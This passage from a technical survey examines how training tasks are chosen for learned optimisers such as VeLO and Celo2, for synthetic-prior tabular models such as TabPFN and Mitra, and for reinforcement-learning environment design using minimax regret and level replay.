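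These results are impressive, but the 83 tasks resemble the training tasks. The researchers designed them to be more conventional than the sampler's often odd combinations, and small enough to train in under an hour on one chip. VeLO's performance on larger and less familiar problems is better evidence that it generalises. It matched or beat tuned Adam on five of six much larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and it did well at training object detectors, which were not among its training tasks.

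### Where VeLO failed

Metz and colleagues also report where VeLO did badly, and each case has a counterpart in the training distribution.

| Failure | What meta-training contained |
|---|---|
| Falls behind, and may become unstable, above about 500 million parameters | Only a few tasks with even 5% as many parameters |
| Gets worse as runs approach and pass 200,000 steps | Runs of up to 20,000 steps, then fine-tuning on runs of up to 200,000 |
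| Struggles to continue a finished training run | Only runs that started from random weights |
| Does worse than Adam at teaching a simulated ant to walk | No reinforcement learning |

The distribution of training tasks explains the third failure best. VeLO's inputs include the planned length of the run and its current position in it, and no training task went past the planned end. Continuing a run past that point without restarting VeLO therefore gives it an input that could not have occurred in meta-training. In a test on 620 tasks, this was the worst of the methods tested in 52% of cases. Restarting VeLO on the partly trained network often made the loss jump, which is also unsurprising, since VeLO had never started from trained weights in meta-training.

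For long runs, the evidence is good but less direct. On a chemistry problem, VeLO was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs. The decline began near the length of the longest runs in meta-training.

Missing tasks are a weaker explanation for the other two failures. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the small optimiser Celo2 on four tiny image tasks, so its training also included no large networks or reinforcement learning. Yet it remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, and it matched well-tuned Adam on Atari games, where VeLO plateaued at much lower scores. The comparison favours Celo2 somewhat, because the researchers tuned its step size for each task, while VeLO sets its own. Even so, leaving large or reinforcement-learning tasks out of training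 cannot be enough on its own to make a learned optimiser fail on them.

Nobody has retrained VeLO with the missing tasks added, which would be the direct test. A simple comparison can mislead, as the results on graph networks show. These networks, which process data about connected objects such as atoms, were absent from meta-training, and VeLO's only clear loss on the MLCommons tasks was on a graph network. But the chemistry problem on which it did so well in shorter runs also used one.

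### The form of the update rule

A designer can build useful behaviour into an update rule instead of relying on the training tasks to teach it. For example, to help an optimiser handle weights of any scale, a designer can train it on tasks with many different scales or make its step size proportional to the size of the weights. If such choices about the rule matter enough, a better design might have achieved the same results as VeLO with less compute and without its enormous task distribution.

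The clearest test comes from Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, who meta-trained five kinds of update rule on the same four image tasks. Celo, their own design, uses a small network to propose a change to each weight and a separate scheduler to set the overall step size. They tested each optimiser on 17 of VeLO's 83 test tasks. The score is the final loss of the best-tuned Adam run divided by that of the learned optimiser, so a score above 1 means the learned optimiser reached a lower loss. The table gives the interquartile means with and without task augmentation, which here means only the change of units described above.

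| Update rule | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Network that adjusts Adam's settings | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent design from 2020 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Simple design from 2022 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| VeLO's design, reduced in size | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| Celo | 1.07 | 1.20 |

Each column shows the effect of the rule, and each row shows the effect of the tasks. The rule makes the larger difference overall, but augmentation alone raises the 2020 design from well below Adam to level with it. The score also depends on how the outer loop trains the rule. Celo learns its update rule first and its scheduler afterwards, and its score fell from 1.20 to 0.89 when the researchers trained both together.

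The simple design in the table, which Luke Metz and others published in 2022, is a small network that treats each weight separately. VeLO's more elaborate design reached a lower loss when VeLO's team compared the two on small networks trained on four 8-by-8 datasets, but it generalised no better in Celo's test. A more flexible rule can fit its training tasks better without doing better on new ones, as Baxter's theory would suggest when there are few tasks.

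Moudgil and colleagues say Celo outperforms VeLO, but this is true only when both are meta-trained on the same small budget of 24 GPU-hours. The released VeLO, which used 4,000 TPU-months, scored 1.41 on the same 17 tasks. VeLO's full-size design scored 0.96 with the small budget and no augmentation. How much of this 0.45 difference is due to the larger task distribution is unknown, because the released version also had more meta-training and a different objective. The 17 tasks also resemble VeLO's training tasks much more than Celo's.

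Celo was unstable on larger tasks from MLCommons. Replacing its learned update rule with Adam while keeping the learned scheduler made training work, although the final results still trailed those of tuned optimisers. Four tiny tasks were evidently enough to learn a usable schedule, but not a robust update rule of this form.

Celo2 keeps the tiny tasks and changes the rule, mainly by rescaling every update to a standard size. Using a simpler version of Celo2, its designers measured how several choices affected the loss of a language model with 30 million parameters.

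| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.81 |
| With a separately learned magnitude for each weight's update | 3.90 |
| Without rescaled updates | 3.96 |
| With a learned magnitude averaged over each layer | 4.08 |
| Without task augmentation | 4.42 |

Removing the augmentation did by far the most harm. A change to the training tasks was therefore the most important ingredient in this comparison, even though the optimiser's success seems to be evidence for the design of the rule. The same language model also guided the design, so this is not a fully independent test.

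The version with averaged magnitudes takes that feature from STAR, a 2022 optimiser that James Harrison and others designed for stability. VeLO did better than STAR on the 83 test tasks, but STAR was trained on only one task and also has a different design, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether the training tasks or the update rule made the difference.

Some designers build in a rule for handling larger networks. Benjamin Thérien and others (2024) combined learned optimisers with maximal update parametrisation, a recipe for adjusting a network's starting weights and step sizes to its width. According to Moudgil and colleagues, this helps learned optimisers generalise to wider and deeper networks and to longer training runs. It could plausibly fix part of VeLO's trouble with larger networks without any large training tasks.

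The drawback of building in so much is that it leaves less for the system to learn. The full version of Celo2 also uses a hand-designed procedure, taken from the recent optimiser Muon, that makes each update affect many directions about equally. In one comparison on a language model with 124 million parameters, the only difference was that Celo2 applied this procedure to a learned update, while Muon applied it to an ordinary running average of gradients. The final loss was 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon. On that task, at least, nearly all of the final performance came from the hand-designed parts.

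### Short practice runs and long tests

Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) take this approach further in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*. They meta-trained an optimiser on four networks with fewer than 10,000 parameters each, in runs of 160 steps. The meta-training took less than one GPU-hour. They then used the optimiser to train BERT-Tiny, a small language model, for 100,000 steps, 625 times as long as the meta-training runs.

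The optimiser's form makes this less surprising. It stores averages of past gradients over different periods, combines them using non-negative weights that add up to one, and multiplies the result by a learned factor between 0 and 2. Every update is therefore at most twice a weighted average of past gradients, however unfamiliar the task. VeLO's update rule is far less constrained, so it has more ways to produce a harmful update.

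BERT-Tiny's final validation loss was 3.46 with the learned optimiser and 3.81 with Adam. However, in the learned optimiser's run, Adam still updated the embeddings and the output layer, the parts of the network that handle individual words. When the learned optimiser updated everything, its loss was 3.89, slightly worse than Adam's 3.82 in the matching run. The same happened on a second language model. Choi and colleagues used Adam's default settings throughout, so a tuned Adam might have done better.

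The experiment shows that an optimiser can stay stable over long runs without being trained on long tasks, if its form is restrictive enough. It is much weaker evidence that training on short runs is enough for an optimiser to learn to optimise well.

Other results suggest that longer practice runs do help. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) argues that meta-training is still biased towards short runs on particular tasks, and that much of the computation is redundant. Its method moves computation to the later stages of training, where the learned optimisers fail. This substantially improved long runs for two forms of update rule and took less than seven GPU-hours. The method also trains the optimiser with expert guidance, so the improvement can't be attributed to the longer runs alone.

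The benefit of longer runs also depends on the rule. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained Celo and the reduced version of VeLO on runs of up to 5,000 steps and tested both at 10,000. Celo scored 1.85 and the reduced VeLO only 0.34. How much the training tasks matter therefore depends on the rule. A flexible rule needs more kinds of task than a restrictive one because it has to learn from them what its designers did not build in.

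### Why people still choose by hand

Metz and colleagues point out that there is no standard or automated way to collect optimisation tasks. Someone has to specify a network, a dataset, a loss and a run length, and check that the combination works. Existing benchmarks are attractive because other people have already done this. Celo and Celo2 both take their four image tasks from VeLO's team, who had used them to compare designs.

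Testing a choice of tasks also takes a lot of compute, because each comparison needs its own meta-training run. Leaving out VeLO's nine families one at a time, to find out how much each contributed, would take 36,000 TPU-months at the original scale. Even for Celo, the researchers ran 15 versions of each design, with different random seeds and learning rates, and each run took up to 24 GPU-hours.

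The compute needed for meta-training has since fallen so far that it no longer justifies skipping such comparisons. At Celo2's 4.5 GPU-hours per run, nine runs that each leave out a different task family would take about 40 GPU-hours. In 2025, Moudgil and colleagues treated the effect of the training distribution as out of scope. A year later, they wrote in the Celo2 paper that low-compute meta-training makes better selection of training tasks possible.

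Testing a learned optimiser now takes more computation than meta-training it. By the usual estimate, a single training run of the largest model used to test Celo2 takes about 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations, many times what one GPU can perform in 4.5 hours, and the researchers normally tried seven step sizes for each optimiser. Comparing dozens of task distributions this way would take so much computation that researchers are likely to use small networks instead. They would then be relying on fast tasks for testing as well as training, and would still need to check whether the best distribution for small networks is also the best for large ones.

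## Artificial training tasks for tabular data

Tabular data offer the clearest test of task design on problems that people actually have. A prior-fitted network labels a new table in seconds, so its designers can quickly check it on dozens of real datasets, whereas every serious test of a learned optimiser requires a training run. The network's training tasks also come largely or wholly from a synthetic prior written from scratch. If researchers swap that generator for another and keep the network and the training budget fixed, any real change in accuracy must come from the tasks.

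For decades, gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, were the default method for prediction on tabular data. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on a recent version of TabPFN, pretrained tabular networks have replaced them as the strongest predictors on standard data, where the rows are independent and come from the same source.

The generator that produces a network's training tables acts as its prior, and so supplies most of what the network assumes about tables. In *TabPFN*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) designed the generator mainly for numerical tables without missing values. On 18 such datasets, the network took less than a second to match automated systems that were given an hour for each. It generally did worse when tables had missing values or columns of categories, such as occupations. In *Accurate predictions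 on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) describe a successor that handles both, after training on generated tables that contain both. They also changed the architecture, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new generator alone.

### How a generator makes a table

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables in which each variable depends on its causes and some random noise. The generator for the 2025 TabPFN uses one to make each table:

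1. Draw the overall settings, such as the number of rows and columns and the size of the causal graph.
2. Draw a random graph of nodes joined by arrows, without loops. An arrow from A to B means that A helps determine B.
3. Give each arrow a random function, which may be a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that sorts values into categories.
4. For each row, put random numbers into the nodes that have no causes and pass them along the arrows, adding noise on the way.
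5. Pick some nodes at random as the columns and one as the label. The other nodes stay hidden.
6. Distort some of the columns, round some values into bins and delete others.

In a small example, A is a random number, B is 2A plus noise, and C is 1 if A is positive and 0 otherwise. The table has B as its only input column and C as the label. One row has A = 0.8 and noise of 0.1, so B is 1.7 and the label is 1. Another has A = −0.05 and noise of 0.3, so B is 0.2 and the label is 0. A positive B usually, but not always, goes with a label of 1, so the network has to learn how confident to be. B and the label both depend on A, so B helps predict the label without causing it. In other tables, the label causes the input columns, as a disease causes symptoms.

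The tree-based generator used for Mitra, a tabular model from Amazon, first fits a decision tree, or a collection of trees, to artificial data to get an arbitrary rule for labeling rows. It then draws new rows from a simple distribution, such as a normal one, and draws their labels from the probabilities that the fitted trees assign. A "directly sampled" variant skips the fitting and picks each tree's columns and thresholds at random.

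Tree-based tables contain patterns with sharp steps, such as a label that changes when one column passes 0.3 while another is below 1.2. The columns come from a simple distribution, so nearly all the structure is in how they relate to the label. Causal tables also have structure among the columns.

### Mitra's three criteria

Several designers had mixed causal and tree-based tables by rule of thumb. In *MITRA*, Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied which priors to include in the mixture. They trained a separate model on each of six priors, then tested every model on tables from every prior and on real tables from TabRepo, a public benchmark.

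Their measure is the AUC, or area under the curve. For a label with two values, it is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two sick patients get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.5 and 0.2. The sick patient has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

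Zhang and colleagues judge a prior by three criteria:

- *Performance* is the AUC on real tables of a model trained on that prior alone.
- *Diversity* is high if a model trained on the prior gets a low AUC on new tables from the same prior, which they take as a sign that the prior is hard to overfit.
- *Distinctiveness* is high if models trained on other priors get a low AUC on its tables.

| Prior | AUC on its tables after training on it | AUC on its tables after training on causal tables | AUC on real tables after training on it |
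|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.857 |
| Extra trees | 0.871 | 0.751 | 0.847 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.971 | 0.892 | 0.843 |
| Decision tree | 0.951 | 0.876 | 0.839 |
| Random forest | 0.761 | 0.708 | 0.831 |
| Directly sampled forest | 0.984 | 0.960 | 0.849 |

(Extra trees and random forests both average many randomised decision trees. Extra trees choose their splitting thresholds more randomly.)

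To extend a mixture S, the selection rule adds the prior

$$j^*=\arg\min_{j\notin S}\;\max_{i\in S}\;G_{ij}$$

where G<sub>ij</sub> is the AUC of a model trained on prior i and tested on tables from prior j. For each candidate, take the best score that any model from the current mixture gets on it, then add the candidate whose best score is lowest.

The causal prior is the natural starting point because the model trained on it does best on real tables and the prior also counts as diverse. When it is the only prior in the mixture, the rule adds the prior with the lowest score in the third column. Directly sampled forests score 0.960 and would add almost nothing. Extra trees score 0.751 and random forests 0.708, so the rule adds random forests, even though the model trained on them did worst of all on real tables.

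Random forests also have the lowest score in the second column, so diversity is not a reason to reject them. Only their performance on real tables counts against them, and the rule does not specify how to weigh the criteria against each other. Suppose a designer subtracts λ times the third column from the fourth and adds the prior with the highest result. Extra trees then beat random forests if λ is below 0.37 and directly sampled forests if λ is above 0.01. This wide range is consistent with the judgment of Zhang and colleagues, who rate extra trees above directly sampled forests despite a slightly lower score on real tables. But a designer who cared more about distinctiveness could use the same matrix to justify choosing random forests.

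The rule also doesn't specify when to stop adding priors or how often to use each one. Zhang and colleagues' final mixture combines causal tables with tables from extra trees, gradient boosting, decision trees and random forests. If the rule continues from random forests, it adds extra trees, gradient boosting and decision trees, in that order, and leaves directly sampled forests until last. It therefore selects the same priors as the mixture but differs in which ones it prioritizes.

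Mitra had the highest average AUC, 0.905, when Zhang and colleagues combined three classification benchmarks. Attic, an earlier model that mixed causal tables with only decision trees, scored 0.903, and the 2025 TabPFN scored 0.901. In this comparison, Mitra and Attic had extra training on each dataset. TabPFN did not, but it ranked even lower with that training. Mitra's more elaborate mixture seems to give a real but small gain.

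### Diverse tables or noisy ones

A low score on a prior's own tables may mean that the tables are varied, but it may also mean that their labels are partly random. If a generator assigned every label by coin toss, all models would score 0.5 on its tables. The generator would count as extremely diverse and distinctive, so the selection rule would add it, even though a network could learn nothing from it except to ignore the columns.

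The random-forest prior seems to have some of this problem. On random-forest tasks, a model trained on random forests scores 0.761, while models trained on extra trees and single decision trees score 0.766 and 0.768. These differences are too small to matter, given how much scores vary from table to table. But if the forests contained rich patterns of their own, training on them should have given the first model an advantage. More likely, all three models are close to a ceiling set by noise in the labels.

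A better measure would compare each score with what is achievable, as algorithmic regret does for reinforcement-learning levels. A rough version subtracts the third column of the table from the second, which gives the improvement from training on a prior instead of on causal tables. The improvement is 0.120 for extra trees, 0.079 for gradient boosting, 0.075 for decision trees, 0.053 for random forests and 0.024 for directly sampled forests. This measure uses no real data, yet it moves extra trees to first place and random forests down to fourth.

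Whoever writes a generator of artificial tables can often calculate the best possible accuracy, rather than using a trained network's score as the limit. *Seldon TFM family*, a November 2026 report from the company Neuralk-AI, includes stress tests on artificial tables with known label probabilities. In one, the label depends on whether the number of ones in eight binary columns is odd or even, and 5% of the labels are flipped. The best possible accuracy is 95.4%. Both of the company's open models and one rival reached it, another came close, and the other six scored between 51% and 67%. Those six fell short almost entirely because they missed the pattern, not because of noise.

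Many designers discard tables that look unpredictable in order to remove noise. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tests each generated table with a simple extra-trees model and rejects it if the model can't beat a constant guess. In the main stage of training, this removed about 35% of classification tables and 25% of regression tables, and the network learned somewhat faster. The filter throws out pure noise, but also any table whose pattern is too intricate for extra trees. Removing optimisation tasks on which existing optimisers fail has the same weakness.

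### Adding realism and stress

The synthetic prior that Bouadi and colleagues introduced in May 2026, called O'PRIOR, starts from the complaint that generated tables are too well-behaved. It has four components:

- A causal generator draws on five families of functions, including trees, neural networks and processes that unfold over time. Its "hybrid" version combines several families in one table.
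- A realism module adds extreme values, redundant columns, wrong labels and missing values. Some values go missing at random, some depending on another column, and some depending on the missing value itself, as when people with high incomes decline to state them.
- A stress module makes the rows to be predicted differ from the labelled ones. For example, it adds columns that predict the label well in the labelled rows but weakly, or in reverse, in the others.
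- A curriculum moves from mild distortions to severe ones during training.

To isolate the effect of the prior, Bouadi and colleagues trained the same small network, nanoTabPFN, on 40,000 tables from each prior. They tested it on 21 datasets from TabArena, a widely used benchmark, and 31 from OpenML-CC18. The table shows average AUC.

| Training tables | TabArena | OpenML-CC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Original TabPFN generator | 0.576 | 0.519 |
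| First TabICL generator | 0.636 | 0.575 |
| TabICLv2 generator | 0.791 | 0.724 |
| Basic causal families | 0.788 | 0.741 |
| Basic, with stress | 0.801 | 0.781 |
| Basic, with strong realism | 0.832 | 0.813 |
| Hybrid only | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Basic and hybrid | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| Basic and hybrid, with stress | 0.819 | 0.806 |
| Basic and hybrid, with strong realism | 0.830 | 0.801 |
| Full version with curriculum | 0.819 | 0.825 |

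The hybrid generator alone beats the full version on TabArena and almost equals it on OpenML-CC18. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that mechanisms, realism and stress each contribute independently, but their results don't support this well. Strong realism raises the score on TabArena by 0.043 when the causal families are basic, but lowers it by 0.003 there and by 0.030 on OpenML-CC18 when the hybrid generator is already present. The components seem to partly substitute for one another. Bouadi and colleagues suspect that 40,000 tables are too few to learn from so much variety at once, and that the curriculum fills some of those 40,000 with easy tables. Both explanations are plausible, and a longer training run would test them.

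The stress module has a further disadvantage on these benchmarks. The labelled rows don't show which column will stop being predictive, so the best a network can learn is to rely less on any column that looks too predictive. This helps when conditions change between the labelled and unlabelled rows, but on ordinary benchmarks they don't change, and ignoring a good column lowers accuracy. Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests hardly measure what the stress module is for.

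### The same priors after longer training

The original TabPFN generator's score of 0.576 is hardly better than guessing, which is strange for the prior behind a successful model. But *Towards Evaluating Data Priors for Tabular Foundation Models* (Türkmen, Kaya and colleagues, June 2026) used nanoTabPFN to compare 11 priors on 16 TabArena datasets, and two priors based on TabPFN's original design scored 0.852 and 0.857.

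The two studies differ in their test datasets and the sizes of their generated tables, but most obviously in the amount of training. Türkmen and colleagues trained on 250,000 tables with one update per table. Bouadi and colleagues made 10,000 updates, each on four tables. A short run favours priors from which a network learns quickly, which are not necessarily the ones that produce the best network in the end. Much of the spread in the O'PRIOR table may therefore reflect how quickly a network learns from each prior.

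With the larger budget, the nine synthetic priors scored close together, from 0.833 to 0.866. Three of them came from the first TabICL generator, which scored 0.864 with neural networks as the causal functions, 0.836 with trees, and 0.865 with a mixture of the two. The mixture had the best average rank of all 11 priors, 2.69, compared with 3.50 for neural networks alone. As with Mitra, adding trees to neural networks brought a modest gain. Türkmen and colleagues used each generator's default settings and caution that tuning could change the order.

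These comparisons are limited because they all use a single small architecture. Qu and colleagues found that the value of a prior depends heavily on the network that learns from it. Their model, TabICLv2, has both a new architecture and a new generator. The old architecture trained on the new generator's tables only matched the old TabICL. A version of the new architecture trained on the old generator's tables did worse than the old TabICL, and its validation loss began to rise halfway through training. Only the two changes together produced a much better model. A ranking of priors for nanoTabPFN may therefore be wrong for a larger or better network.

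### Does a prior need to resemble real tables?

If networks work best on tables like those they were trained on, a designer could judge a generator by comparing its tables with real ones, without training a network. Türkmen and colleagues tried this with 15 statistics, including the number of classes, the correlations among columns and how well a linear model can separate the classes. They also built two priors from real tables as a reference point.

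Similarity to the real tables only partly explained performance. One of the TabPFN-style priors was among the most similar but ranked in the middle, with a score of 0.852. A prior based on nearest neighbours was among the least similar and still scored 0.846. Priors from the same software library tended to resemble each other even when they used different mechanisms, so seemingly minor coding choices may matter as much as the mechanism a prior is named after.

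Zhao and colleagues studied the same question using finished models. They described each table by 21 statistics and generated 1,024 tables for each of four models. A real dataset counts as covered if it is closer to some generated table than that table's fifth-nearest generated neighbour is. TabICLv2's generator covers 58% of TabArena's classification datasets, while a reconstruction of the generator for another model, TabSwift, covers none. TabICLv2's coverage falls to 37% if the definition uses the first neighbour instead of the fifth, and rises to 84% if it uses the twentieth, but the ranking of the generators stays the same.

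Models whose generators came closer to the real datasets also tended to predict better, mostly because TabICLv2 ranked first on both measures. When any two of the other three models were compared, the one with the closer generator did better on only 29% to 65% of datasets, depending on the pair and the benchmark. The relationship mostly disappeared after Zhao and colleagues subtracted each model's average closeness. Closeness to a particular dataset therefore doesn't reliably indicate which model will do best on it. The four models also differ in architecture and training, so TabICLv2's lead may have little to do with coverage.

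Comparing statistics is still useful for finding gaps in a generator. Zhao and colleagues found that none of the four generators produced missing values, and that for most of them the largest difference from the uncovered datasets was in the shapes of individual columns. Designers can fix both gaps without knowing how well similarity predicts accuracy.

### Current practice

Seldon, Neuralk-AI's family of models, shows that a fairly simple training recipe can now work well. The open versions learn only from tables generated from causal graphs, following TabPFN and TabICLv2. The generator draws a random graph and relates its variables through linear, smooth and step-shaped functions. It removes values from half of the tables, often in several columns, and discards tables with unpredictable labels.

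On 16 November 2026, the larger open model, with 213 million parameters, ranked fourth among 109 entries on TabArena's official leaderboard, though its margin of error overlapped with those of the three entries above it. A version with 27 million parameters ranked seventh. On BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, the larger model ranked second of 42 entries on datasets with randomly split rows. It ranked fourth when datasets whose test rows come from a later time or a different group were also included. The model has no special handling for those datasets. Neuralk-AI reports even better results on its own benchmark, but an independent leaderboard is stronger evidence.

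The high rank shows that a model can reach near-leading accuracy without training on real tables. It is weaker evidence for the quality of Seldon's generator, because the network is also new. In one stress test, the label flips rapidly as a single column increases. Seldon scored 92%, close to the best possible 94.5%, while TabICLv2 scored 50%. Seldon's generator may produce more tables of this kind, but its network also converts each number into a set of waves before processing it, which should help with this pattern.

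### Tuning a prior to its benchmark

A synthetic prior has dozens of settings. If they are chosen by trying many combinations and keeping the one that does best on real datasets, the final score will be too high if it is measured on those same datasets. Suppose a team tries 100 priors that are equally good, and that chance moves each measured AUC by about 0.005. The best measured AUC of the 100 will be about 0.0125 too high, which is three times Mitra's lead over the 2025 TabPFN.

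For the 2025 TabPFN, Hollmann and colleagues chose the prior's settings by random search, but they scored the candidates on development datasets that did not overlap with the test datasets, so the final test remains fair. Zhang and colleagues kept selection and testing less separate. They judged their six priors by scores on real data from TabRepo, which was also one of the benchmarks on which they tested Mitra. Choosing among six candidates can't inflate the result much, and Mitra also did well on two benchmarks that were not used in the matrix.

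Qu and colleagues went furthest in the other direction, designing TabICLv2's generator mostly without experimental feedback because fine-grained comparisons are impractical and "are prone to overfitting validation datasets". They relied instead on general principles, above all making the tables as varied as possible. Their observations of real data still influenced the design. For instance, they had seen real tables in which many columns have the same number of categories, so they made this more likely in generated tables.

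Separate test data keep a single paper from tuning its model to a benchmark, but they don't keep a whole field from doing so over many papers. Once a leaderboard is public, teams can copy the designs that do well on it, and new models that do badly may never be published. Zhao and colleagues also found that 26 of TabArena's 51 datasets are in TALENT, another popular collection, so good results on both are less independent than they look.

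A prior is meant to match the tables that people have, so tuning it to real data is reasonable in itself. A hospital, for example, can properly tune a generator on its own past records and test the result on later ones. Tuning becomes risky when researchers treat a public benchmark both as a sample of everyone's tables and as an impartial test of the model.

### Training on real tables instead

The most direct way to match real tables is to train on them. *Seldon TFM family* mentions two models that do this. TabDPT learns from a collection of real tables, and Real-TabPFN continues training the 2025 TabPFN on selected real tables. Hollmann and colleagues chose generated data for the 2025 TabPFN to avoid problems with privacy, copyright and limited supply, and to keep test datasets out of the training data.

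Contamination is a practical problem because public tables circulate in many copies. Türkmen and colleagues took their real training tables from OpenML, a public repository that also hosts their test datasets, so they had to search for duplicates and near-duplicates by comparing sizes, column statistics and digital fingerprints.

Their results also show that the way a table is turned into tasks matters. When the network always had to predict the column that the dataset's creators had chosen as the label, it scored 0.781, the worst result among the 11 priors. When the label was a randomly chosen column, the score rose to 0.844, even though the datasets were the same and the two sets of tasks had similar statistics. Türkmen and colleagues think fixed labels probably did worse because the network kept seeing much the same problems.

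Picking a random column as the label turns one table into many tasks. A table with 20 columns has 20 possible labels, and each can be paired with more than 500,000 subsets of the other columns, which gives about 10 million tasks. Most of them overlap heavily, so the number overstates the variety. Still, Türkmen and colleagues cite work by Ma and others (2025) in which a network trained on tasks from just one real table learned to predict on new tables.

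Even with random labels, real tables did worse than seven of the nine synthetic priors in this comparison, possibly because the collection was small. At a larger scale, TabICLv2, trained only on generated tables, beat a version of Real-TabPFN that was tuned and combined several models. But continued training on real tables did improve the 2025 TabPFN, so the two sources may work best together. Settling this would require training a model like TabICLv2 with and without real tables, then testing both versions on datasets that have never been public. Comparing finished models isn't enough, because their architectures also differ.

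## Choosing tasks when the target tasks are unknown

A hospital knows what it will need to predict, so it can tune its training tables to its own patient records. Someone who trains a general-purpose robot or a learned reinforcement-learning rule often has no comparable data. Researchers have proposed three principles for choosing tasks without it: prepare for the worst case, give simple tasks more weight, or derive the tasks from the environment.

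### Minimax regret

Suppose a designer knows which levels could come up but not how often each one will. The designer can then use *minimax regret*, which means choosing the system whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. The following example has three kinds of level and two trained systems.

| | First kind | Second kind | Third kind | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
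| Best achievable score | 10 | 6 | 0 | | |
| System A | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| System B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A and B have the same worst score, 0, because no system can score any points on the third kind of level. Minimax regret selects B, because its largest regret, 3, is smaller than A's. If only the first two kinds of level occur, A has the better average whenever the first kind makes up more than 60% of levels. At 90%, for example, A averages 8.3 and B averages 6.8.

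An opponent could pick levels to maximise regret, playing against a system that can switch at random between A's behaviour and B's. They reach a stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, when the system behaves like A 40% of the time and the opponent picks the first kind of level 60% of the time, the second 40% and the third never. The average regret is then 2.2, lower than the largest regret of either A or B. Minimax regret therefore also selects a task distribution, the mixture that such an opponent would settle on.

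The designer still has to specify the set of possible levels and put their scores in comparable units. If someone divided all scores on the second kind of level by ten, the largest regret would be 1 for A and still 3 for B, and the choice would flip.

Minimax regret is most useful against rare failures. In the coin game described earlier, if the coin moves in only 1% of levels, running right scores better on average than looking for the coin. But running right has a maximum regret of 1, compared with 0.02 for looking, so minimax regret favours looking however rarely the coin moves, as long as the set of levels includes some where it does. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies the principle to such failures, training both on a fixed distribution of levels and on levels selected for high regret.

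### Random levels, PAIRED and level replay

Researchers call the automatic choice of levels *unsupervised environment design*. In most of this work, they train an agent to handle new levels directly instead of learning a rule for training other agents, but the levels play the same role as tasks.

The simplest method, *domain randomisation*, draws every level at random from a generator. It needs no extra computation, but many of the levels may be trivial or impossible.

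Michael Dennis and others introduced PAIRED in 2020 to train for minimax regret. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how PAIRED trains a level generator together with two agents, a student and an antagonist. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus the student's, which estimates the student's regret. The generator gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail, or for a level that both have mastered. It therefore has to find levels that are possible but still too hard for the student. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) explains that, in theory, a student in equilibrium with a regret-maximising generator has minimax regret. In practice, the antagonist's skill limits how accurate the regret estimate is, much as A2C's performance limits the accuracy of algorithmic regret in GROOVE.

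*Prioritized Level Replay* replaces the trained generator with a search through random levels. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, describe its two alternating steps:

1. Generate random levels, let the agent play them, give each a score that estimates regret, and store the highest-scoring ones in a buffer.
2. Train the agent on levels from the buffer, favouring those with high scores and those it has not replayed recently.

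In the "robust" version, the agent trains only on levels from the buffer. Another method, ACCEL, makes small random edits to high-scoring levels, such as moving an object, to find more levels like them.

### When learning stalls

Some regret is impossible to remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze in which the agent can't see which arm leads to the goal. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1. Guessing earns 0 on average, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 1, so the regret stays at 1 whatever the agent learns. In ordinary mazes, the highest reward and the highest regret are both 0.9. Once the agent guesses evenly in the T-mazes, a program that chooses mazes to maximise regret will keep choosing them and hardly ever choose an ordinary maze, even though the agent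 can still improve only in the ordinary ones.

An agent can satisfy minimax regret and still fail on levels it could solve. Beukman and colleagues show this with a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. In some levels the agent can see which one it is, and the reward is 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other. In other levels the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times as large. Guessing on these levels earns about −9.7 on average, compared with a best possible 10, so regret of about 19.7 is unavoidable. On the visible levels, regret can't exceed 2 even if the agent always pulls the wrong lever, so the minimax bound doesn't constrain its behaviour there. Agents trained by level replay with exact regret scores failed on the visible levels because they had almost never practised them.

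Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of minimax problems. After each one, it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that the selected levels can produce, then removes those levels and minimises the largest regret on the rest. Agents trained with ReMiDi always pulled the correct lever when they could see it. In a simulation where a four-legged robot had to walk in some levels and guess a hidden action in others, its walking score was 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with level replay.

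The researchers designed these tests to have high unavoidable regret, and they acknowledge that stalling has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One agent can often do well on every level of those benchmarks, and inaccurate regret estimates may have prevented the selection process from repeatedly choosing levels with unavoidable regret. ReMiDi also requires knowing what situations each level could produce, which is often impractical. Its guarantee, like the others in this field, holds only at equilibrium, which training may never reach.

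### When the estimates are wrong

Level replay usually has to estimate regret, as GROOVE did. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the agent's highest score so far on a level minus the score that its value function predicts. If the agent has never solved a level, its highest score there is zero, so the estimate can't be large even if a better agent would solve the level easily. If the agent always solves a level, the estimate should be near zero, but it will be high if the predicted score is too low.

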